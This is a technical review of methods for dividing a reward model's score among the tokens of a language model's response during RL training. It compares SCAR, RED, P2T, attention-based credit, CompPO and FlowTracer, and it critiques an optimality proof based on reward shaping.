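A gradient at the input embeddings shows how the score would respond to a slight change in the text, whereas a training step raises or lowers the probability of the token that the policy chose. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to connect the two by translating the reward model's gradients into directions in the policy's logits, the raw numbers behind its next-token probabilities. A token's weight depends on how well the direction that would raise the reward agrees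 with the direction of GRPO's update. The weights preserve the sign and the mean of the response's advantage. This is advantage weighting, which multiplies advantages after the algorithm has computed them, whereas SCAR and RED split the reward beforehand.

The main methods differ in several practical ways.

| Method | Reward-model work per response | Can a token's reward have the opposite sign to the score? | What the token rewards add up to |
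|---|---|---|---|
| SCAR | on the order of $N^2$ passes for $N$ pieces | yes | the score |
| SHAP or LIME with softmax | up to the order of $N^2$ passes for $N$ tokens | no | the score, before mixing |
| RED | one forward pass | yes | the score minus the prompt's score |
| P2T | one forward and one backward pass | no | $(n+\eta)R_s$ for a step of $n$ tokens |

They also need different kinds of access. SCAR only needs scores for altered texts, so unlike ABC, it can in principle use a reward model with a different tokeniser from the policy's. RED needs the scoring head's output at every position, and P2T needs gradients.

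### Different credits for "Not good"

The table below shows the credits each method gives for the two-word review. The last row is the advantage for a made-up policy that writes just "Great" in half of its reviews and opens the other half with "Not", followed by "good" 80% of the time and "bad" 20%. "Great" scores 2 and "Not bad" scores 1.

| Credit | "Not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value (SCAR) | −2.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
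| Change from one prefix to the next (RED) | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Leave-one-out (the quantity P2T estimates) | −3.5 | −1.0 | −4.5 |
| P2T reward, from the leave-one-out values | −2.08 | −1.67 | −3.75 |
| Shapley value after softmax (Koo and colleagues) | −0.11 | −1.39 | −1.5 |
| Advantage for the made-up policy | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

SCAR rewards "good", while every other method penalises it. RED penalises "good" more than "Not", and leave-one-out does the reverse. These differences don't come from approximation error, because all the methods start from exact scores in the same four-line table.

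The raw credits from RED, leave-one-out and the Shapley value all measure how much adding a word changes the reward score, but they differ in the order in which words are added. RED uses the order in which the policy wrote them, leave-one-out adds each word last, and the Shapley value averages over every order. Each is accurate for what it measures, and all three coincide when words don't interact. In practice they will often differ, because language is full of negation, qualification and words that only make sense together.

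This weakens the claim that direct attribution is the principled alternative to a heuristic. Direct attribution is principled once someone has chosen the question it should answer, but that choice needs a justification. For training, the justification would have to come from what the policy should learn. No method's row matches the advantage, because the advantage depends on what else the policy might have written, and none of the methods uses this information.

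### Where the measurements are weak

The softmax that Koo and colleagues use undoes much of the SHAP explanation. It turns a negative SHAP value into a small positive share, so a harmful word in a good response still gets some reward, exactly as in ABC. When the score is negative, the words that helped most get the largest penalties. For "Not good", the Shapley values are −2 and 0.5, which the softmax turns into shares of 0.08 and 0.92. Multiplying these shares by the score of −1.5 puts nearly all of the penalty on "good", the word that had helped. The average test scores in their experiments were well above zero, so this reversal may have been uncommon there, but a preference model's zero point is arbitrary, so its scores need not be positive.

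The softmax also shrinks differences between tokens in long responses. If a 100-token response scores 5 and its fully masked copy scores 0, the average SHAP value is 0.05. A token with ten times that value gets only $e^{0.45}\approx1.6$ times the share of a token with the average value. The reward could therefore be split almost evenly across tokens, even after thousands of passes through the reward model to compute the SHAP values.

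P2T takes absolute values, which discards the signs, so a token that lowered the score of a good step earns a larger bonus than a token that had no effect. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* reports an average accuracy of 52.6% with the signs and 53.8% without them. But the paper's earlier conference version gives the same two figures for a different comparison, between two ways of computing the gradient estimate, so it's hard to rely much on either.

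Gradients also describe only the effect of tiny changes around the actual text, and replacing a word with a null token is a large change. Suppose the score depends on one word as $3\tanh(2u)$, where $u$ runs from 0 at the null token to 1 at the real word. The curve is nearly flat at $u=1$, so the gradient estimate of the drop is 0.42, while the true drop is 2.89. A word that has pushed the score close to its ceiling can therefore look unimportant. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two embeddings reduces the error but requires a backward pass for each point.

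Then there is the question of what counts as an absent word. SCAR uses blank spaces, Koo and colleagues use a mask token in their worked example, and P2T uses the padding token. With P2T, the choice made a substantial difference to the trained policy's average accuracy on mathematics problems:

| Null token | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Average of all embeddings | 52.5% |
| Vector of zeros | 51.4% |
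| End-of-turn token | 50.3% |
| No attribution, step scores only | 50.6% |

The worst choice, the end-of-turn token, eliminated the whole benefit of attribution. This is probably because the token signals a finished response, which matters to a model that judges responses, so inserting it adds information instead of removing some. The padding token isn't completely neutral either, since it also marks the boundaries between documents in these models.

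The most basic difficulty is that reward models learn from complete responses, but most of these methods use them to score partial ones. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, criticizes methods that score partial responses for this reason, and presents SCAR, which Zhang co-developed, as the solution. But SCAR also scores partial responses, and its blanked-out texts are often stranger than RED's. RED scores the beginning of a response the policy wrote, whereas SCAR may score a sentence with its verb missing. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the reward model can score such texts meaningfully. If it can't, the credits faithfully describe how gaps affect the model's score, which may have little to do with why it scored the original highly. Reading attention weights avoids this problem, and so does P2T's gradient, because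 both use only the original response.

Cao and colleagues replace the pieces outside $S$ with blank spaces. They also describe a better definition of $v(S)$, which keeps the pieces in $S$, has the policy rewrite the rest many times, and averages the scores. The reward model would then see only complete responses. For prefixes, this average is the policy's value function, so the change from one prefix to the next would be the advantage. But this definition requires many new samples for every subset, and a policy that writes from left to right can continue a prefix much more easily than it can fill a gap in the middle.

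Li and colleagues argue that a redistribution doesn't have to be optimal to help. They tested this by adding random noise to RED's credits while keeping the total fixed. They found that the policy still trained better than with the sparse reward, even when the noise was as large as the normal variation between tokens.

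## The case that useful credit need not be a faithful explanation

Chan and colleagues and their critics agree that credit should reflect whatever produced the reward score, but disagree about how well attention tracks it. A third view is that credit doesn't have to reflect this at all, because token credit is one component of a training method and should be judged by whether the policy learns faster or ends up better. RED's success with deliberately noisy credits already suggested this.

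*Let Credit Follow Computation* (Shi, Kang and Zhu, 2026) argues that most research on attention examines whether it explains a prediction, whereas training only needs a signal that improves the updates. The paper requires that control experiments show the signal's pattern within each response matters, and that the signal's failures be bounded. Without the first requirement, any change that happened to raise a benchmark score would count as good credit assignment.

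The recent evidence for this view comes from mathematics problems and puzzles, where a program checks the final answer, rather than from preference training. There is no reward model, so there is no learned score for attention to explain. The attention weights belong to the policy, and most of the methods use them to adjust advantages that GRPO has already computed. These results therefore can't show that ABC divides a reward well, but they do test whether attention can improve training without being a faithful explanation. They also include several controls that the ABC experiments lacked.

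### Boosting the tokens that later text returns to

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, sort a model's attention heads by how far back they look on average. The 30% with the shortest reach are "local" heads and the 30% with the longest are "global" heads. Two metrics follow:

$$\text{WAAD}_t=\sum_{s\le t}\bar A^{\text{loc}}_{t,s}\,\min(t-s,\,10),\qquad \text{FAI}_s=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T(s)|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T(s)}\bar A^{\text{glob}}_{t,s}$$

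Here $\bar A_{t,s}$ is the attention that position $t$ gives to position $s$, averaged over the local or the global heads. The first metric, windowed average attention distance, is the attention-weighted average distance from a token back to the tokens it attends to, with each distance capped at 10. If the local heads give 0.5 of their attention to the previous token, 0.3 to the one before it and 0.2 to a token 40 positions back, the metric is $0.5+0.6+2=3.1$. This metric tends to be high at the start of a new phrase and low in the middle of a stock phrase, such as at "way" in "by the way". The second metric, future attention influence, is the average attention that the token at position $s$ receives from the positions in $\mathcal T(s)$, which are 10 to 100 tokens after $s$.

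Peaks in future attention often coincide with peaks in look-back distance or come just after them. In 70 grade-school mathematics problems, 52.5% did, compared with 36.9% expected by chance. Li, Dong and colleagues interpret this as a rhythm in which one token introduces a step and the next supplies information that the rest of the solution relies on.

For training, they take the top 40% of tokens on a metric and multiply their GRPO advantages by 1.5. In the Canberra example, a boosted token's advantage would be 1.23 instead of 0.82. The boost never changes an advantage's sign, so boosted tokens in a wrong answer receive a larger penalty. The version that worked best combines the metrics. If a heavily attended token follows almost automatically from the words before it, part of its boost moves back to the token that introduced it. This addresses the problem of "berra", which later text might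 well attend to even though the policy's real choice was "Can".

To check that future attention reflects influence, Li, Dong and colleagues replaced single tokens with the model's own likeliest candidates for that position and let it continue. They then measured the proportion of content words the two continuations shared. The overlap averaged 0.534 after replacements at highly attended positions and 0.631 at little-attended ones, and was lower for the highly attended positions in 87% of trials. So the metric carries information about influence, although replacing a little-attended token also changed much of the text. They do not describe matching the two groups for uncertainty or place in the response, either of which might account for some of the difference.

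The training results are stronger evidence. The table shows percentage accuracy on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target, and average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks. The model was Qwen3-4B for Countdown and Qwen3-8B for mathematics, both open models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters respectively.

| Tokens with a 1.5-fold advantage | Countdown | Mathematics |
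|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 52.6 | 39.4 |
| Random | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| High entropy | 57.7 | 40.1 |
| Large change in look-back distance | 59.9 | 41.3 |
| High future attention | 60.4 | 42.1 |
| Both metrics combined | 63.1 | 43.2 |
| Lowest-ranked on both metrics | not reported | 32.5 |

The random control matters because boosting 40% of the tokens makes the average advantage 20% larger, which could help on its own. Random boosting barely helped on mathematics, and boosting the lowest-ranked tokens did serious damage, so the ranking must contain useful information. The evidence is less clear on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, where boosting random tokens raised accuracy by 5.4 points, from 83.9% to 89.3%. That is more than half of the 9.6-point gain from the combined method.

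The recipe is also sensitive to its settings. Boosting the top 20% or 60% instead of the top 40% cut the mathematics average from 43.2 to between 40 and 41. On the smaller model, plain GRPO averaged 37.1 and the combined method 39.2, but taking attention from the top third of the layers gave 36.4, and averaging over all heads gave 36.5. ABC makes both of these choices, reading the last layer and averaging every head. A reward model may differ, because its last-layer attention feeds the score directly, but these results are a reason not to assume that every attention map is a usable signal. Li, Dong and colleagues ran these comparisons on the same benchmarks as their main results and give no error bars, so the chosen settings probably look somewhat better than they would on new problems.

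### Letting attention decide how far credit travels

Shi and colleagues put attention in a different place. Their method, CompPO, is a variant of PPO in which attention controls how much credit passes from later tokens to earlier ones. It uses how concentrated a token's attention is and ignores which positions the attention goes to. With $a_{ti}$ for the final-layer weight on position $i$ and $n_t$ for the number of available positions, the calculation is

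$$H_t=\sum_i a_{ti}^2,\qquad c_t=\frac{\log(n_tH_t)}{\log n_t},\qquad \kappa_t=0.1+0.8\,\sigma\!\big(4(c_t-\tfrac12)\big)$$

Suppose there are 100 available positions. Attention spread evenly over all of them gives $c_t=0$, attention on a single one gives $c_t=1$, and attention spread evenly over ten gives $c_t=0.5$. The last step turns $c_t$ into a gate $\kappa_t$, which is about 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 in these cases. The gate then enters PPO's advantage estimate twice:

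$$\delta_t=r_t+\kappa_tV(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\kappa_t\hat A_{t+1}$$

A token with concentrated attention therefore keeps more of the value and credit that come after it. Shi and colleagues justify the gate only with empirical results, not with a theory of what the token contributed. They say that attention concentration does not identify which token earned the reward, and they disclaim causal attribution.

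Over five training runs of Qwen3-4B, CompPO reached 61.4% on 500 held-out mathematics problems, compared with 53.8% for GRPO. CompPO also has a new value network that uses the policy's attention to pool earlier text, so the researchers tested the two changes separately. The fixed gate in this table equals the average of the attention gate.

| | Standard value network | New value network |
|---|---|---|
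| Fixed gate of 0.61 | 52.6% | 56.4% |
| Attention gate | 55.2% | 61.4% |

The attention gate added 2.6 points with the standard value network and 5.0 with the new one. To find the source of the 5.0 points, the researchers shuffled the gate values among the tokens of the responses, which preserves their distribution but breaks their link to the text. Accuracy was 58.7% with shuffled gates and 59.7% when each gate was replaced with the average for its position in the response. The position averages contain no information about the particular response, yet they recovered 3.3 of the 5.0 points. The remaining 1.7 points (95% interval 1.5 to 1.8) depended on the attention in each response.

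The effect is small but carefully isolated. It is harder to interpret, because the gate makes credit fade very fast. At the average gate and with $\lambda=0.95$, credit shrinks to 58% of its size with each token, so less than 0.5% is left after ten tokens. With no discount, the usual choice in RLHF, the same $\lambda$ leaves 60% after ten tokens. The value network's targets fade in much the same way, and the solutions could run to 16,000 tokens, so it is hard to see how a reward for the final answer reaches the early reasoning. The fixed gate has the same problem, so the comparison between the gates is fair, but a fixed gate close to 1 with the new value network would have been a stronger baseline.

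CompPO's lead over GRPO also depends on the test. The training procedure changed in response to accuracy on the 500 problems. On seven separate benchmarks, CompPO averaged 61.7% and GRPO averaged 57.5%, but a single GRPO run with four times as many responses per update reached 60.2%.

### Following attention to the answer

A token can attract a lot of attention from text that leads nowhere. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, try to count only the attention that eventually reaches the answer. Their method, FlowTracer, treats the tokens as points in a network, with a link of strength $W_{ik}$ from token $i$ to each later token $k$ that attends to it. It works backwards from the answer to calculate how strongly each token connects to it, and then rescales the links:

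$$h(i)=\sum_{k>i}W_{ik}\,h(k),\qquad W'_{ik}=\frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

Suppose a token has a link of 0.4 to a useful intermediate result, whose connection to the answer is 0.5, and a link of 0.6 to an aside, whose connection is 0.1. The token's own connection to the answer is then $h=0.20+0.06=0.26$. After rescaling, 77% of the token's flow goes through the intermediate result and 23% through the aside, although the aside's attention weight on the token is larger. FlowTracer sends one unit of flow from the prompt to the answer through these rescaled links and multiplies the advantage of the 40% of tokens with the most flow by 1.5.

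On Qwen3-8B, FlowTracer averaged 43.4% on the same five mathematics benchmarks, and on Countdown the smaller model reached 63.2%. The simpler metrics gave almost identical results, at 43.2% and 63.1%. FlowTracer's added complexity seems to matter more when responses are long. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, it averaged 48.6% on Qwen3-4B, compared with 47.3% for the combined metrics and 44.8% for GRPO.

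Two follow-up experiments bear more directly on whether credit has to be an explanation. The first tested which tokens produced the gain. High-flow tokens are often punctuation marks, line breaks and recurring symbols. On Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO averaged 37.1% and FlowTracer 39.4%. Boosting only the high-flow delimiters reached 38.8%, about three-quarters of the gain, while boosting only the high-flow content words reached 37.6%. Cao and colleagues had criticised ABC for crediting a full stop with the sentiment of a film review. Such credit looks absurd as an explanation of the score, but in this experiment extra credit for punctuation produced most of the gain. This may be because a model sums up one step and starts another at delimiters. Dong and colleagues did not report a run that boosted randomly chosen delimiters, so it isn't clear how much the flow calculation adds beyond finding the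 punctuation.

The second experiment weighted tokens by the amount of flow itself, whereas the main method uses only the ranking. A few tokens carry most of the flow, and the average dropped to 28.7%, far below plain GRPO. Raising the fixed boost from 1.5 to 2 also lowered the average, to 33.3%. Attention was useful for choosing which tokens to emphasise mildly, but using it to measure how much emphasis each token deserved was harmful. ABC relies on the second use. It need not fail in the same way, because it splits a fixed total before PPO computes the advantages, but these results do not support proportional shares.

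### Separating content from position and uncertainty

*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) objects that methods of this kind estimate a token's importance entirely from heuristics internal to the model. Someone who holds the third view can accept that description. An objection that is harder to answer is that attention may only be an indirect measure of something simpler, such as a token's position in the response or how uncertain the policy was.

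Uncertainty could plausibly explain why the look-back metric is useful for assigning credit. Average entropy at the metric's peaks was 0.36, compared with 0.24 over all tokens. Boosting high-entropy tokens directly achieved about half of the combined method's gain on Countdown but less than a fifth on mathematics with Qwen3-8B, so entropy explains at most part of the benefit. Neither Li, Dong and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues report a control that boosts tokens based on position alone. CompPO includes that control but does not control for uncertainty.

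*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared attention entropy with both the policy's uncertainty about the next token and token position. Attention entropy is low when a token draws on a few earlier positions and high when it draws on many, so it is roughly the reverse of CompPO's concentration. Its correlation with the policy's uncertainty was only −0.19 over about 98,000 tokens. Training on a fifth of the tokens, chosen for low attention entropy, was stable but levelled off early, while choosing a fifth with high attention entropy made five of eight runs collapse. Training only on the front of each response largely failed, and training only on the back did worse than using every token, so neither position rule reproduced the pattern.

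In the same experiments, training on a random fifth of the tokens gave 42.6% accuracy, against 43.6% for training on all of them. If training can ignore four-fifths of the tokens and lose only one percentage point, the updates are highly redundant, and a modest gain from one selection is weak evidence that the selected tokens were responsible for the reward.

Li, Wu and colleagues got their best results by emphasising tokens with low attention entropy early in training and gradually shifting towards those with high attention entropy. This raised the average on four mathematics benchmarks from 34.4% to 37.4%. The schedule fits the third view well, because a token's contribution to an answer does not depend on the training step. A weight that changes with the step therefore can't faithfully measure that contribution, though it can still be a good way to pace learning.

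*VAttnPO* (2026) reports that, in models that process images and video, credit based on visual attention raised average accuracy from 71.0% with GRPO to 73.5%. A version that used only position scored 70.8%. Another version permuted the credits among the tokens and scored 70.9%, so nearly all of the gain depended on matching the right credit to the right token.

Another result makes it hard to infer from better training that the tokens given more credit were more important. In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) recomputed the probability of each token in finished solutions under two added prompts, one calling the solution correct and brilliant and the other calling it wrong and terrible. The most sensitive tokens were mainly interchangeable ones, such as "Wait", "But", "Therefore" and full stops. The probabilities of digits and mathematical operators hardly changed.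 Among tokens whose probabilities shifted under both prompts, more than 91% shifted in the same direction, so the shifts were a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When He and colleagues reduced the credit for the most sensitive tokens, the policy did better than with GRPO.

FlowTracer increases the credit for much punctuation, whereas this method often decreases it, and both improve on GRPO. The experiments differ in their details, and nobody has measured how much the two sets of tokens overlap. But if methods can move credit in partly opposite directions and still get good results, a gain in accuracy does not show that a method has found the decisive tokens. This does not count against the third view, which is only about learning, but it does weaken any argument that cites better training as proof that attention is faithful.

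### Influence on later text and influence on reward

Attention from later tokens is at best a measure of influence on later text. Training needs to know something else, namely whether a different choice would have changed the expected reward. When a checker looks only at the final answer, the two are related by an inequality. Let $V_a$ and $V_b$ be the values after choosing token $a$ or token $b$ somewhere in the reasoning, and let $D$ be the total variation distance between the continuations, a number from 0 (the same distribution of text) to 1 (no text in common). Then

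$$|V_a-V_b|\le (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,D$$

If the reward is 0 or 1 and $D$ is 0.1, the choice of token can change the chance of success by at most ten percentage points. A token with no influence on later text deserves no credit, so there is good reason to ignore it. A large $D$ does not guarantee a large change in the chance of success, because two very different solutions can be equally likely to succeed.

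In the replacement test by Li, Dong and colleagues, changing the word at one highly attended position altered the reward or left it the same, depending on the replacement. The problem asks how much a man spends on yogurt in 30 days, and the original response opens by setting out to determine "how much" he spends. When they changed "much" to "many", the model worked out the number of multipacks instead of the price of each yogurt, and the word overlap was only 0.383, but the answer was still $75. When they changed "much" to "long", the model answered a different question and got it wrong.

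Dong and colleagues measured this on a larger scale. They cut 500 solutions at random points, blocked attention to 20% of the earlier tokens, and let the model continue.

| Blocked tokens | Final answer changed | Correctness reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |

High-flow tokens clearly matter to the outcome, and more than future attention alone would suggest. But correctness reversed only about a third as often as the answer changed. Blocking a token's information also differs from choosing another token, which is what the policy would have to learn to do.

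Another difficulty is that these metrics depend on text the policy writes after the token. Suppose tokens A and B each lead to a correct answer half the time, so neither deserves credit, and that a correct response has an advantage of 1 and a wrong one −1. If correct solutions refer back to A and wrong ones do not, A gets the 1.5-fold boost only in correct solutions, and its average update is $(1.5-1)/2=+0.25$. If the pattern is reversed for B, its average is −0.25, and the policy learns to prefer A even though it is no better than B. How often this happens is unknown, but attention can differ between right and wrong answers. In CompPO, the average gate was 0.64 in correct responses and 0.57 in incorrect ones.

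Preference training weakens the link further, because a reward model scores the whole response. If a helpful answer ends with "you idiot", the insult lowers the score, but its future attention influence is zero because the metric starts counting ten tokens later. Tone, format and politeness can all affect the score directly, whereas a checker of final answers ignores them. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that FlowTracer needs a clearly marked answer, which most chat responses lack. *AnchorCredit* (2026) extends policy attention to structured outputs with several separately checked parts, but it too relies on rewards that a program can verify.

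The closest thing to a test in preference training is the variant of ABC that used the policy's attention. On film reviews, it did little or no better than the sparse reward. But it averaged attention across all the heads and assigned credit in proportion to that average. Both choices did badly in the reasoning experiments, so a more selective signal might do better.

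## Does the optimality proof make faithfulness unnecessary?

Chan and colleagues also defend attention by arguing that a poor split of the reward cannot change the goal of training. They offer a proof (Proposition 3.1) that any policy optimal for the ABC reward is also optimal for the original reward, and conclude that ABC has no downside for finding a policy that maximises reward. If they are right, unfaithful attention weights might slow training but could not misdirect it.

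The proposition is true in the sense that ABC doesn't change which policy has the highest expected total reward. But the same is true of any split of the reward whose shares add up to 1. The guarantee also doesn't carry over to training, because PPO doesn't weight each token by the total reward.

### Shaping with a potential

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to help an agent learn, but these can teach the wrong behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent on a bicycle for making progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect the extra reward repeatedly.

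Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a safe way to add rewards. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and pays the agent the change in potential at each step:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The discount $\gamma$ is normally 1 in RLHF, so the intermediate potentials cancel, and the extra rewards from state $s_t$ to the end add up to the final potential minus $\Phi(s_t)$. The final potential must be zero in every terminal state, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. The sum is then $-\Phi(s_t)$, which is the same whichever token the policy picks next, so the ranking of the possible tokens does not change.

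Even an absurd potential is safe in this sense. Suppose a designer gives "The capital is Can" a potential of −3 and every other state a potential of 0. Choosing "Can" now loses 3 points, but choosing "berra" gains 2 + 3 = 5, so the total from "Can" onwards is still 2. The total for "Sydney" is still −1.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result, that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make the agent's best policy suboptimal for the original task unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a language-model example in which each chosen token gets a bonus based on a model's log-probability for it. These bonuses don't cancel, so they can change which token is best.

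### Proposition 3.1, line by line

The proposition concerns a slightly different reward from the one ABC uses in training. It keeps the whole score at the last token and adds the attention shares on top:

$$\hat r_t=\alpha_t R+R\,\mathbb 1[t=T]$$

The proof starts from the theorem of Ng and colleagues, so it only has to find a potential whose change at each step is $\alpha_t R$. It proposes a running total of the rewards paid so far:

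$$\Phi(s_t)=R\sum_{i<t}\alpha_i$$

Each new token adds one term, $\alpha_t R$, to this sum. The proof ends there.

The objections that follow, and the derivations in the rest of the section, are this reference's own analysis.

The algebra is correct, but a potential must depend only on the current state, and this one also depends on text the policy has not yet written. In the earlier example, each of the words "The capital is" received 0.152 when the response ended with "Canberra" and −0.1 when it ended with "Sydney". The same three-word state would therefore need a potential of 0.456 in one case and −0.3 in the other.

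Chan and colleagues' notation partly deals with this by defining $R$ as the score of the response that the policy would go on to write. If the policy always picks its most likely token, there is only one such response. But suppose it would have written "Canberra" and instead picks "Sydney". The potential changes by −1.456, from 0.456 to −1, but ABC gives "Sydney" only −0.7. The missing −0.756 is the change in the rewards of the three earlier words. So the formula fails when the policy departs from its usual choice, and optimality depends on comparing that choice with the alternatives. Chan and colleagues suggest averaging when the policy samples its tokens, but the average still leaves out the change in the earlier rewards.

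The potential also breaks the rule about terminal states, since it ends at $R$ instead of zero. The added rewards therefore double the total to $2R$. Doubling doesn't change how responses rank by reward alone, though it would halve the relative strength of the KL penalty. The ranking is preserved only because Chan and colleagues rescale the weights to sum to 1 over the response, which they mention in a footnote. Suppose a response scoring 4 receives 20% of the attention and one scoring 3.5 receives 80%, with the rest in each case falling on the prompt. Without rescaling, their totals would be 4.8 and 6.3, and the worse response would rank higher.

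A simpler argument gives the right conclusion for the version that ABC uses in training, which mixes the attention reward with the sparse one:

$$\sum_t \hat r_t=\beta R\sum_t\alpha_t+(1-\beta)R=R$$

Every response keeps its original total reward, so every policy keeps its original expected total. This argument also covers $\beta=1$, where Chan and colleagues say their proposition does not hold because their proof treats the attention reward as an addition to the sparse reward, and at $\beta=1$ no sparse reward is left.

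The optimality proof does not depend on where the shares came from. It would also hold for random shares, equal shares, or attention weights in reverse order, so it is not evidence that attention is faithful.

Other methods come with similar claims. Cao and colleagues present their guarantee for SCAR as a case of potential-based shaping, but their proof shows only that the Shapley values add up to the score and never constructs a potential. Koo and colleagues use a running total as their potential, like the one in the ABC proof, but with SHAP or LIME values from the finished response in place of attention. They apply a softmax to those values before using them in the training rewards, so the potential does not match the rewards that the policy receives.

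Preserving the total is not enough. If a developer gives the whole score to the first token, "The", the totals are unchanged. But the reward-to-go is then zero at both "Can" and "Sydney", so an algorithm that uses reward-to-go learns nothing about which city to name.

A valid shaping proof doesn't ensure good learning either. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, tested two exploration bonuses in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key and open a door. Both provably preserve the optimal policy, but one also subtracts the average bonus from each bonus before the last. In one setting, agents trained with the subtraction finished in about 52 steps on average, while those trained without it took about 636 steps out of a maximum of 640, so they almost never finished.

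### What reward-to-go leaves out

A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the log-probability of each chosen token $a_t$ in proportion to a weight $W_t$:

$$g=\sum_t W_t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

If $W_t$ is the total reward for the response, every token has the weight $R$, exactly as with the sparse reward, so ABC is safe but has no effect. The same is true with GRPO in its usual form, which computes one advantage from each response's total reward.

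PPO estimates advantages from reward-to-go, which leaves out the rewards of earlier tokens. The usual justification is that a token cannot affect rewards the agent has already received, so leaving them out reduces noise without changing the average update. With ABC, however, a token can affect the rewards of earlier tokens. For example, the reward for "The" is unknown until the response is complete, and it depends on which city the policy names three words later.

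Let $m_t$ be the attention mass still to come, meaning the combined share of token $t$ and everything after it. At $\beta=1$,

$$G_t=R\sum_{i\ge t}\alpha_i=R\,m_t$$

and the omitted part is $R(1-m_t)$. PPO is therefore pushed towards tokens with a high average value of $R\,m_t$, when it should be favouring tokens with a high average value of $R$. The first token is unaffected, because $m_1$ is always 1. The distortion can grow later in the response, where $m_t$ is smaller and can vary more in relative terms.

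In the running example, this does little harm. The reward-to-go is 1.544 at "Can" and −0.7 at "Sydney". With the policy's 60–40 probabilities, the advantages are about 0.90 and −1.35, compared with exact values of 1.2 and −1.8. The update is a quarter smaller but is in the right direction. The direction is always right when one choice leads only to positive scores and the other only to negative ones, because multiplying by $m_t$ can't change a score's sign.

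Forbes and colleagues derived the closest published statement of the problem, a condition for potentials that depend on arbitrary variables. The quantity that shaping adds to the expected return from step $t$ must not depend on the action at step $t$. For ABC at $\beta=1$, that quantity is the average of $-R(1-m_t)$, which usually depends on the action. Their method for making a bonus safe assumes that no bonus depends on later actions, but ABC's rewards do.

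Bahrpeyma similarly points out that the standard theorem for changing potentials does not by itself cover information that is unavailable when the agent acts. The review classifies ABC as reward redistribution rather than shaping proper, so the shaping theorems don't apply to it directly. But it accepts that ABC has its own preservation proof. Neither work applies these conditions to Proposition 3.1.

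An earlier method had a related problem. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the method, published in 2015, converted any ordinary reward into potential-based form using potentials that depended on the action as well as the state. Later work showed that this conversion could change the optimal policy.

### Two endings with the same score

The distortion is clearest when two choices are equally good. Suppose the policy has written all but the last token of a response, and that token is equally likely to be a full stop or an exclamation mark. The reward model scores both versions at 4. The full stop would get 30% of the attention in its version, and the exclamation mark would get 90% in the other.

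| Last token | Score | Attention share | Reward-to-go | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Exclamation mark | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | +1.2 |

The average reward-to-go is 2.4, which gives the advantages in the last column. The earlier tokens receive 2.8 when the response ends with a full stop and 0.4 when it ends with an exclamation mark, so both totals are 4. But the update for the last token doesn't include those earlier rewards, so the policy learns to prefer the exclamation mark only because it receives more attention.

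The policy can even learn to prefer a worse response. The exclamation mark has the higher reward-to-go whenever its version scores more than 1.2/0.9, or about 1.33, so the policy could learn to prefer a response scoring 1.4 to one scoring 4. Always choosing the full stop would still earn the higher total reward, as the optimality result implies, but the updates would lead the policy away from that choice.

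Keeping part of the score at the end reduces the distortion. With $\beta=0.5$ and equal scores of 4, the advantages shrink to −0.6 and +0.6. The KL penalty also limits how far the policy moves. In practice, the size of the distortion depends on how much attention shares differ between plausible next tokens, and the difference between 0.3 and 0.9 may be unusually large.

If nearly all the attention always falls on the last token, $m_t$ is close to 1 everywhere and ABC becomes the sparse reward again, with almost no distortion but also no dense signal. This case matters because the full stop received most of the credit in Cao and colleagues' film-review example.

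An even split causes no distortion when all responses have the same length, since $m_t$ then depends only on position. When lengths vary, it favors the longer of two equally scored responses if the score is positive and the shorter if it is negative. Suppose the policy can stop at token 10 or continue to token 20, and both responses would score 4. At token 10, the reward-to-go is 0.4 for stopping and 2.2 for continuing, so continuing looks better. If both scored −1, the reward-to-go would be −0.1 for stopping and −0.55 for continuing, so stopping would look better.

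### The effect of the arbitrary zero

Preference training determines only the differences between scores, so subtracting 5 from every score leaves an equally good reward model. With a sparse reward, this shifts every return by the same amount, and an accurate value network cancels the shift. GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average, and *RLBFF* (2025) relies on this normalisation to cancel an approximately constant bias in its rewards.

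ABC multiplies the shift by the attention mass. Adding a constant $c$ to every score gives

$$G_t=R\,m_t+c\,m_t$$

and the second term varies with the token. In the two-ending example, subtracting 5 turns both scores into −1:

| Last token | Shifted score | Reward-to-go | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | −1 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Exclamation mark | −1 | −0.9 | −0.3 |

The policy now learns to prefer the full stop, even though the reward model's preferences and the attention weights have not changed. If $c$ is large and positive, the policy mainly learns, at every position, to choose tokens that leave a lot of attention weight for later tokens, and if $c$ is large and negative, it mainly learns to choose tokens that leave little.

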